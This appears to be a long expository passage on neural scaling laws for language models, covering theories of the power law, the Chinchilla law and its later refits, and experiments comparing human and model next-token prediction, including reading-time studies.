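**Geometry.** Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a model places every passage on a kind of map, with passages that have similar continuations close together. The map, which mathematicians call a manifold, has d dimensions, roughly one for each independent feature that matters for prediction. A model with N parameters can divide the map into about N regions and fit a simple approximation in each. The width s of a region is then proportional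 to N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation has an error proportional to s², and divergence grows with the square of the error, so

divergence ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

Doubling the parameters cuts the divergence by 75 percent if d is 2, but by only 5 percent if d is 53, the value that corresponds to the 2020 exponent of 0.076.

The prediction held when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled. It did less well for language. They measured a dimension of more than 90 inside a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, instead of the predicted 53. The theory allows this, because 4/d is only a minimum for the exponent, but a match would have been much stronger evidence. Their method of measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

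Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. With D training examples on the map, the distance from a new passage to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). They also showed that if data grows but a small model stays the same size, the loss approaches the lowest that model can reach, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D. That plateau doesn't measure the entropy of text, because a larger model would get below it.

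If the geometric theory is right, the power law continues until the loss reaches the entropy, unless data runs out first. The range of model sizes it covers grows exponentially with d, so it should be very wide for language. Sharma and Kaplan mention, however, that the map could be very thin in some directions, like a pancake, and that only very large models could resolve its thickness. Those models would have more dimensions to resolve, so the exponent would be smaller and the loss would fall more slowly.

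**Many separate skills.** Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that only memorises. It gets an item right if it has seen it before and wrong otherwise. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is the chance that the next item is new:

expected error = Σ θᵢ × (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α). With such frequencies, the error falls in proportion to n^(−α/(1+α)). An α of 0.105 gives an exponent of 0.095, the same as in the 2020 data law. The model resembles Dębowski's endless list of facts.

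In Hutter's model, the error keeps falling as a power law if the list of items is endless. If there are only m items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, in proportion to e^(−n/m). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the same contrast. If the list were finite but the items had unequal frequencies, the curve would look like a power law, with no sign of a coming change, until the learner had seen most of the rarest items. The remaining error would then vanish quickly.

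In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced memorised items with skills and pieces of knowledge, such as adding two numbers or continuing a numbered list. A network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and a larger network has room for more. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, a network with n skills has an excess loss proportional to n^(−α). Michaud and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial task made of 500 separate puzzles. The network learned each puzzle quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

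Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on real language with Pythia, a family of openly available models. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, which under the theory implies that skill frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.083. They then grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters the smallest model would need to adjust to predict them better, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory but tests it only weakly. Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually across several model sizes, so each prediction would have to draw on many skills at once. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

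The theory also implies a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. If the exponent for parameters is 0.076, the exponent for data should be 0.071, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095.

If skills explain the curve, loss keeps falling as long as there are skills left to learn, but each new skill lowers it by less. At an exponent of 0.083, halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. However hard a skill is to learn, its effect on the average loss depends heavily on how often it is needed to predict text. An ability that matters only in a few physics papers would barely change the loss, so a model could come very close to the entropy of text without it. The theory doesn't address whether any of these rare skills are ones that no human has.

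The geometric and skill-based theories may both be partly right. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a single model that includes both as special cases. In this model, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

**The statistics of text.** Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data from two properties that they measure in the text itself. One is the γ of Hilberg's conjecture, the rate at which uncertainty falls as context grows. The other is β, the rate at which the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. The link is proportional to n^(−β), while the random noise in a sample of D tokens is proportional to 1/√D. A model can detect the link only where it exceeds the noise, so the longest context it can use is

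n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The excess loss with that much context is proportional to n*^(−γ), and therefore to D^(−γ/(2β)). For Wikipedia, with γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, the predicted exponent is 0.141, and doubling the usable context takes about 3.7 times as much text. For simple AI-written stories, the predicted exponent is 0.185. The curves Cagnetta and colleagues measured agreed with both predictions within the margins of error. The researchers had not used those curves to choose γ or β.

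This could explain why the better designs of 2017 lowered the curve without making it steeper, since the exponent would depend on the text. Loss would keep falling towards the entropy rate as more data makes longer contexts usable. It would stop falling earlier if the usable context reached the maximum length the model can read, because more data could not extend it further. But the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at a time.

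They also cite evidence that power laws can arise in other ways. Barkeshli and colleagues found one in models trained on random walks through networks of points, data with no explicit power-law structure. Liu and colleagues found that a power law can arise simply because a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions.

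## 2022: data, not model size, becomes the limit

After the scaling laws of 2020, developers spent most of their extra compute on bigger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that such models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They calculated that a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times its text would reach a lower loss with the same compute. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

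The 2022 formula for loss has one term for the size of the model, one for the amount of text, and a constant. It gives estimates of how low the loss could go on a given amount of human text and how much loss would remain with unlimited text. These estimates turned out to be much less certain than the published constants suggested.

### How to divide a fixed budget

Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a large model that sees little text and a small one that sees a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best choice in three ways:

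- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss.
- They fixed nine budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. Loss is high if the model is too small to learn much, and also if it is so large that the budget runs out after little text, so the results for each budget form a valley. A fitted parabola gives the lowest point.
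- They fitted a single formula for loss to the final results of all these runs.

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Valleys at nine budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Single formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

The 2020 advice was to use most of any extra compute to make the model larger. The new estimates imply that ten times the compute should go toward about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and this ratio became the usual rule of thumb. The parabola is an approximation, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that it can bias the estimates. Here, though, the estimates agree closely with those from the method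 that uses no parabola.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace their disagreement with the 2020 advice partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. If a run stops before the rate has come down, its loss is higher than if the schedule had been planned for that length. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took losses from the middle of runs, so short training looked worse than it is. This mattered most at small budgets, where the best run is short, and it made the best model for those budgets look too small. The best model size therefore seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

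Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve of lowest loss against compute bends slightly, so very small models are a poor guide to large ones. They tested the two laws directly by training the model each recommended for a budget of 10²¹ operations. Their model, with 2.8 billion parameters, reached a lower loss than the 2020 law's model, with 4.7 billion. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of the disagreement that later researchers identified, including how each team counted parameters and how carefully it tuned the training.

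Chinchilla was the large-scale test. It correctly answered 67.6 percent of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0 percent. Its loss was also lower than Gopher's on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public text collection. On web pages, for example, it was 0.667 bits per byte instead of 0.691. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the losses because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and may have seen more of the test text. Some of the improvement also came from a change to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters.

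### The law and its three terms

The single formula is now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

As in the 2020 laws, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The equation's form comes from comparing three predictors. An ideal predictor's loss is the entropy of the text. The best Transformer with N parameters does somewhat worse because its capacity is limited. A Transformer trained on D tokens does worse still because it has seen a limited sample of text and taken a limited number of training steps. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss of the ideal predictor, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited size and limited data.

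For Chinchilla, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520. This gives

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / 4,870 + 410.7 / 2,520 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94

with a difference of 0.01 from rounding. If the model had unlimited parameters but the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term would vanish and the loss would stop near 1.85. With 70 billion parameters and unlimited text, it would stop near 1.77.

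For a model trained on D tokens, the law gives a lowest possible loss of 1.69 + 410.7 / D^0.28, however large the model is.

For Gopher, the law gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. The 0.05 comes from limited size and the 0.25, five times as much, from limited text. Doubling the text would lower Gopher's loss by 0.04, while doubling the parameters would take the same compute and lower it by only 0.01.

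The blogger nostalgebraist argued in a 2022 post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, that training data would soon become a bottleneck for scaling language models, according to *Will we run out of ML data?* by the research group Epoch AI. Another post, *The scaling inconsistency*, had discussed a switch from model size to data as the limit before Henighan and colleagues published their explanation of why the 2020 laws cross. Under the Chinchilla law, models like Gopher had little left to gain from size, and the best use of more compute required training text to grow as fast as model size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion on 216 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) examined whether people have written that much.

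The bound holds only for the training method behind the law. A method that learned more from each token would have a smaller data term and could reach a lower loss on the same text. Hoffmann and colleagues mention one candidate, a model that looks up passages in a database while it predicts. The lookups effectively increased the amount of text it saw in training about tenfold. Their runs went through the data less than once, so D stands for both the amount of different text and the length of training. The law can't show which of the two limited a model. Repeating text would separate them, since it lengthens training without adding new text.

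### The 2024 refit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula. They recovered data on 245 training runs from a chart in the original paper. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The published formula fitted these runs badly.

There were two reasons. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. The paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. In addition, the published margins of error were far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 runs.

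They left out five runs that had very little text for their size and fitted the same kind of formula to the other 240:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

For Chinchilla, the versions compare as follows:

| | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Data term | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
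| With unlimited parameters | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| With unlimited data | 1.77 | 1.78 | 1.90 |

The refit predicts a loss only 0.04 higher than the printed law does, but its constant is 0.13 higher and its data term is less than half as large. In the printed law, limited text accounted for two thirds of Chinchilla's loss above the constant, whereas in the refit it contributes about as much as limited model size. Most of the loss that had been attributed to limited data is now part of the constant, which more data can't reduce.

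Some conclusions depend on which constants are used. By the printed law, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, just above Chinchilla's 1.937, so no model could have matched Chinchilla without more text. With the unrounded constants, the infinite model's loss would be 1.914, below Chinchilla's 1.921. By the refit, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters would match Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens, using about seven times Chinchilla's compute.

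The refit changes the forecasts for data even more. Cutting the data term to 0.01 would take about 30 quadrillion tokens under the printed law and about 350 trillion under the refit. Neither figure is reliable, because both are far beyond the range of the training runs used to fit the formulas.

The practical advice held up better than the constants. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which contradicted the other two methods and the 20 that DeepMind used. Correcting the error gives about 20, which agrees with both. Even so, Besiroglu and colleagues found that any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is compatible with the data for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more.

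Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2 percent from those that a standard formula gives for the same designs. When they repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

Many developers now deliberately train on far more text than the Chinchilla optimum. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which trained on 15 trillion tokens and was still improving, although its Chinchilla optimum was about 200 billion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a small model takes more compute to train to a given loss but less to run, which saves compute overall if many people use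 it. If the refit applied to Llama 3's text, the size term would be 0.17 and the data term 0.03, so size would limit a model like this more than data.

### Why the constant is hard to pin down

The constant always comes from extrapolation, and an invented example shows how fragile that is. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 2.60, 2.30 and 2.10. The drops are 0.30 and 0.20. If loss is a constant plus a power law, every drop is the same fraction of the previous one, here two thirds. The remaining drops are 0.13, 0.09, 0.06 and so on, which add up to 0.40, so the constant is 2.10 − 0.40 = 1.70.

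The same calculation would give 1.78 if the last loss had been 2.11 instead of 2.10, and 1.60 if it had been 2.09. An error of 0.01 in one measurement moves the constant by 0.08 to 0.10 because the constant depends on how fast the drops are shrinking, and both the drops and the differences between them are small.

With hundreds of runs, many such errors cancel out, and Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.03 for their constant of 1.82. That standard error is valid only if the formula is right and the right runs are included. Adding back the five excluded runs raises the constant to 1.89. Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters from every model's count, which matters only for the smallest models, and the constant ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. The colour scale for the losses in the original chart stops at 2.00, so these estimates of the constant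 are at least 0.1 to 0.4 nats below any measured loss.

The choice of formula matters more than any of this. The Chinchilla law adds the size and data terms, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, checked this on two large sets of training runs and found that larger models gain more from extra text than the law implies. They proposed a formula with one more exponent, k:

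loss = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

E is the constant, and setting k = 1 gives the Chinchilla law. On their own 134 runs, the best k was 0.31, which lowered the constant from 1.75 to 1.14. On 404 runs from an earlier project called Farseer, the best k was 0.41, which lowered the constant from 0.45 to 0.03. The two projects' constants are not comparable. On three of Meta's runs that were much larger than those used for fitting, the new formula's average error was 0.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the Chinchilla law. On the largest Farseer runs, the two formulas' errors were nearly equal, at 2.3 and 2.5 percent.

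Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the true floor is close to zero. With k below 1, the shrinking part of the loss falls more slowly at large scale, so the formula can account for a flattening curve without a high constant. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it divides between a constant and a slowly shrinking part. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was much closer to 1, and the new formula did about as well as the old one.

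The uncertainty remains even if everyone agrees on the formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs, and looked for other values of the five constants that fitted at least as well as the standard result. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. So a single published curve is one of many possible fits, and which one a developer gets depends partly on the settings of the fitting program.

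The fit also depends on which combinations of model size and data the runs cover. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, and a fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to two differently chosen sets of runs on Wikipedia. The constant A in the size term was 4.26 million for one set and 239 for the other.

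The constant also depends on the text and the tokenizer. The 1.69 estimate is for DeepMind's mix of web pages, books, news and code, split into tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000. A mix with more code would very probably have a lower constant, since Chinchilla's loss is 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code and 0.86 on Hacker News discussions. Kaplan and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer, so the close match between 1.69 and their guess of 1.7 doesn't confirm either figure.

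### Three claims that the law runs together

**Finite data limits what a model can learn.** This is the best supported of the claims, because loss fell with more text in all these experiments, whichever formula the researchers fitted. The limit would exist even if text had no entropy. Suppose a museum's catalogue always gives the correct year that the museum acquired each painting. A predictor that knew the true distribution would never get a year wrong, but a model whose training text never mentioned the acquisitions would have to guess, however many parameters it had. Dębowski connects this kind of limit to the growth of vocabulary. New words keep appearing as a body of text gets longer, though ever more slowly, and under some further assumptions the neural scaling law follows from that growth.

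**Text has entropy that no predictor can remove**, because what people write varies, but the amount is unknown. A body of text contains only one continuation of each long passage, so it doesn't directly show what else the writer might have written. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that estimating the entropy therefore requires asking people to make predictions, which give only an upper bound, as in the early experiments.

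**The fitted constant equals that entropy.** Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that their constant "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* goes further and treats the constant as a loss no model can get below on large bodies of text. The constant would be such a limit only if the power laws continued unchanged to unlimited scale and an unlimited Transformer matched the true distribution.

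The constant could be above or below the entropy. The Farseer models read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so even if a constant correctly described them, a model that used longer contexts could reach a lower loss. A formula whose shrinking part falls too slowly gives a constant below the entropy, which probably explains the 0.03 from the Farseer runs. A constant of 1.69 or 1.82 is therefore weak evidence about where the loss of future models will stop.

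Recent papers estimate the floor in different ways. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits a separate constant for each dataset. Where the runs don't allow a fit, it uses the lowest loss that any of the models reached, which assumes that the best model has no divergence left. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, for predictions with a context of 512 bytes. The best measured loss was 0.638, from Kimi-K2-Base, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By that estimate, only 7 percent of the best model's loss is divergence. The paper treats the floor as an assumption and repeats its calculations with a floor of 0.638, but it doesn't test a floor below 0.593.

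## 2022: are models already better than people at predicting text?

In 2020, a commonly cited presentation by Steve Omohundro still rated people as better than machines at predicting text, with a perplexity of about 12 per word for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the figure of 12 to a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues. Shen's team had people rate how human various sentences looked, without asking them to predict any words. The team then related the ratings to the perplexity of the models that wrote the sentences, and extrapolated far beyond the best model to estimate the perplexity that would correspond to a human-level rating.

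Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead tested people and models on the same web pages. They ran two experiments. People guessed the next token in the first and judged probabilities in the second.

### Naming the next token

Sixty people played an online version of Shannon's guessing game, guessing tokens instead of letters. Each player worked through a random page from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, making one guess per token. The players were Redwood staff and advisers or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right.

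GPT-3 got 56 percent right on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, an openly available model with 1,400 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, scored higher than every player. These figures leave out the 6.3 percent of cases where the correct token was a line break or something else players could not enter.

The models might have seen some of the test pages in training. Shlegeris and colleagues checked how much that could help by comparing the models' accuracy on two parts of the Pile, one the models had trained on and one they had not. GPT-Neo-125M got 48.1 percent right on the first and 48.3 percent on the second, and the differences for two larger models were equally small.

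In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues had 50 people guess each of the 5,113 words in a podcast transcript from the ten words before it. The group's accuracy was 28 percent, compared with 36 percent for GPT-2.

### How to estimate a person's perplexity

Guesses alone don't give a perplexity, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. People can compare two tokens, though, and comparisons are enough. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives to token x, then

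h(correct token) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(correct token)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including the correct token itself. This works because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the correct word is "tea" and the only alternatives are "coffee" and "water". Someone who favours tea over coffee by 60 to 40 and tea over water by 90 to 10 has ratios of 1, 0.67 and 0.11. They add up to 1.78, so this person's probability for "tea" is 1/1.78 = 0.56, and the loss is 0.58 nats.

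In the second experiment, 54 players read the start of a web page, up to 120 tokens, and saw two candidates for the next token. One was correct and the other came from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The players rated how likely a given candidate was to be correct by choosing one of 11 probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. Shlegeris and colleagues collected 1,640 comparisons covering 120 correct tokens, and pooled them as if all the players had the same probabilities in mind.

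Each correct token had only about ten comparisons instead of 50,000. To estimate the whole sum from these, the calculation divides each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 small gave to the proposed token, then averages the results. A token that GPT-2 small proposes half as often therefore counts twice as much each time it is proposed.

With so few comparisons, the estimate tends to make people look better at prediction than they are. Tokens that a person finds plausible but GPT-2 rarely proposes get a large weight in the sum, and a small sample usually misses them. The sum then comes out too small, which makes the person's estimated probability for the correct token too high. Shlegeris and colleagues measured this error on language models whose true loss they knew, and found that it was at most 0.5 bits with about 40 comparisons per token.

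Other features of the game make people look worse. The players had to give well-calibrated probabilities, which most people do badly, and some found the scoring hard to understand. In the comments on the original blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, one player complained of losing 400 points on a single answer of 30 percent. The 11 buttons also limit how confident a player can be. Someone who chose 99 percent for the correct token against each of 50,000 others would still give it a probability of only 1/(1 + 50,000/99), or 0.2 percent. This limit had a smaller effect in practice because GPT-2 mostly proposed plausible tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues also calculated the models' scores with probabilities rounded to the same 11 values.

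People scored a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, and in the original analysis even a two-layer model with 14 million parameters beat them. Shlegeris and colleagues say the gaps were much larger than 0.5 bits. But they don't claim a precise figure for people, and they attribute part of the high perplexity to poor calibration.

The older experiments provide a rough check. Tokens in this web text average 4.5 characters, so Cover and King's best bettor, at 1.29 bits per character, would have a perplexity of about 56 per token, and the worst, at 1.90 bits, about 370. Ren and colleagues' lowest estimate, 1.22 bits, would be about 45. GPT-Neo-125M has a perplexity of 29 on the Pile, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, has 12. The texts differ, but the people had only 27 symbols to choose from, which should have helped them. Shannon's range corresponds to a perplexity of 7 to 60, though no person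 achieved the score at its lower end.

### Was the contest fair?

Several commenters objected that the players were beginners. The people AlphaGo beat at Go had trained for years and were the best of a large population, whereas nobody trains to predict tokens. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, but they got between 26 and 32 percent right, about the same as everyone else. They were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. This doesn't rule out slow improvement over months of practice. Shlegeris and colleagues think practised people might beat models of up to about a billion parameters, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

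The objection about tokens is stronger. Players had not studied how GPT-2's tokenizer splits text, and guessing the right word but splitting it wrongly counted as an error. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62 percent of the total, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. Part of this change may have occurred because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. In the second experiment, 84 of the 120 tokens were whole words, and analyzing only those did not change the conclusion.

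Roger later commented on the blog post that peer review had shown the original results to be slightly overstated, and that people's trouble with tokens was a big reason for their low scores. He was no longer sure that people do worse than GPT-2 small, but he remained confident that they do worse than the smallest base models in practical use, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters. The 2024 revision of the paper gives GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, as an example of a model that beats people.

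Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, argued that long passages would be a better test than single tokens, because models of the time, unlike people, did not stay coherent over a whole article. The reply was that the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a model that predicts tokens better also predicts passages better. Writing text is a different task from predicting it. Suppose a model gives 1 percent of its probability to nonsense at every step and is otherwise perfect. Its loss on human text is only 0.01 nats per token above the minimum, but a 1,000-token article sampled from it will contain about ten pieces of nonsense. A person would write a better article, even if they were much worse at predicting text.

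The hardest objection to test was that the brain may predict text better than people can report. Reading involves constant unconscious prediction, which the game measures only through deliberate guesses and mouse clicks. Others replied that there was no evidence that this unconscious prediction was better than GPT-3's. People have little reason to learn which of two near-synonyms a writer will choose, even if they understand the meaning perfectly.

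### Evidence from reading times

People read predictable words faster, so reading times can test their predictions without asking them to report any. Psychologists record either how long a reader's eyes stay on each word or how long the reader waits before pressing a key to reveal the next one. They compare these times with each word's surprisal, which is a model's loss on that word. If readers unconsciously predicted as well as the best models, surprisal from better models should match reading times more closely.

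Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite. They used 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, and two sets of reading times, one from 181 people reading ten stories and one from ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. For each model, they measured how much its surprisal improved reading-time predictions based on simple factors such as word length and position in the sentence. In all three families and on both sets, each larger model improved these predictions less than the next smaller one.

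Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible and found that the larger the model, the more it underestimated reading times on names, other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the largest models' surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models', a bigger difference than on the text as a whole. For example, after "Elvis", a large model is nearly certain that "Presley" comes next. But a reader who predicted a name may still read it slowly, because names bring associations to mind, which takes time.

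Studies before about 2022 found that models that predicted text better also matched human reading times more closely. That holds for weaker models, but the trend reverses for stronger ones. In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small matched reading times better than simple word-sequence counts did, and also better than the larger GPT-J and GPT-3. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) compared many models at different stages of training and found that the match improved with prediction accuracy up to a point, then got worse.

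Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to models' memory of their training text and of the text in front of them. A child has experienced at most 100 million words of English by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, so the model is far more likely to know that Elvis was born in Tupelo. They cite a study of readers with expert knowledge in which some training on biology and physics textbooks made a model match the experts more closely, but too much made the match worse. Models also remember the text in front of them almost perfectly. In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024), people read the same text twice. On the second reading, the models' surprisal was close to zero and no longer predicted how long people took to read.

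The evidence is better for long-term memory than for short-term memory. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that models with a more human-like short-term memory predicted reading times less well, the opposite of what Oh and Linzen's account would suggest. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary and propose experiments that test what each reader knows.

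Reading times also support part of the objection about hidden prediction. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that small language models usually predict reading difficulty better than people's own sentence completions do. One reason, according to *Clozing the Gap* (2026), is that a single typed answer doesn't capture the graded expectations people form as they read. So guessing games probably understate human prediction. But small models come closest to those expectations, which suggests that people's hidden predictions aren't nearly as good as GPT-3's.

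That inference depends on how well reading time measures prediction. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites evidence that word frequency alone explains much of the link between surprisal and reading time. Readers may use their understanding of the passage to make better predictions that hardly affect their reading speed, while their eyes respond mainly to simple statistics like word frequency.

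### The average token and the hardest ones

Much of the models' advantage over people comes from knowledge and word choice. One player of the first game reported guessing "sincere" where the text had "congratulations", "deserved" where it had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication". Each guess fits the sense of the passage but counts as completely wrong. Shlegeris and colleagues say that guessing well on web text sometimes takes more factual knowledge than a person could remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the same point about their result, and adds that a model can be better than people at predicting the next token and still be poor at planning.

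Compared with people, the models in these experiments were much better at predicting text than at reasoning. In 2022, GPT-3 predicted web text far better than people did, but some people still outperformed language models on MATH, a set of competition problems. A model with about a billion parameters probably also predicted text better than people, though it wrote less coherently than most adults. Predicting the average token better than people therefore doesn't take more than human intelligence.

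A model can also have a lower average loss than a person and still do much worse on rare tokens. Suppose its loss is 0.5 nats lower than the person's on 99 tokens out of 100, and 5 nats higher on the remaining token, which is the result of a calculation. The model's average loss is still about 0.45 nats lower. Learning to do the calculation as well as the person would reduce the model's average loss by only 0.05 nats.

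The argument that perfect prediction needs more than human ability is about tokens like that last one, where the predictor has to work out something that the writer spent time on or looked up. Neither experiment sorted tokens by what it takes to predict them, and the 120 tokens of web text in the second experiment may not have included any that required a long chain of reasoning.

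## 2020 to 2023: the argument that predicting text is harder than writing it

Between 2020 and 2023, three people developed the argument that predicting text well enough takes more than human intelligence: the essayist Gwern Branwen, OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The last fractions of a bit

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) described what a model learns as its loss falls. The model first learns letter frequencies, then which words exist, and then which words tend to occur together, which takes its loss from 8 bits per character to just under 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. After that, the improvements get smaller and harder to learn.

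One of Branwen's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that knows nothing about names and gender, and splits its probability equally between "he" and "she", loses one bit on that word. Over the sentence's 73 characters, that averages only 0.014 bits per character, although every reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Contradictions across longer passages, such as a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than 0.0001 bits per character. Branwen argues that the errors remaining late in training are rare ones that take reasoning to avoid.

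Branwen put the human score at about 0.7 bits per character, which left models more than 0.4 bits behind. In Branwen's view, a model that closed this gap would truly understand what it read and could replace people in any writing job. But the best human results in the betting and guessing experiments had been above 1.2 bits. DeepMind's Chinchilla got below 0.7 bits per byte on web pages in 2022, and it still answered about a third of the exam questions in MMLU wrong. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model can clearly score below 0.7 without understanding everything it reads. Abilities may appear in the order Branwen expected, but at different losses.

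The essay also mixes units when it says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 (in bits) to 1.73 (in nats). In nats, the loss fell by a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73. If anything, the correction helps the argument, because GPT-3's new abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, came with a smaller drop in loss than the essay claims.

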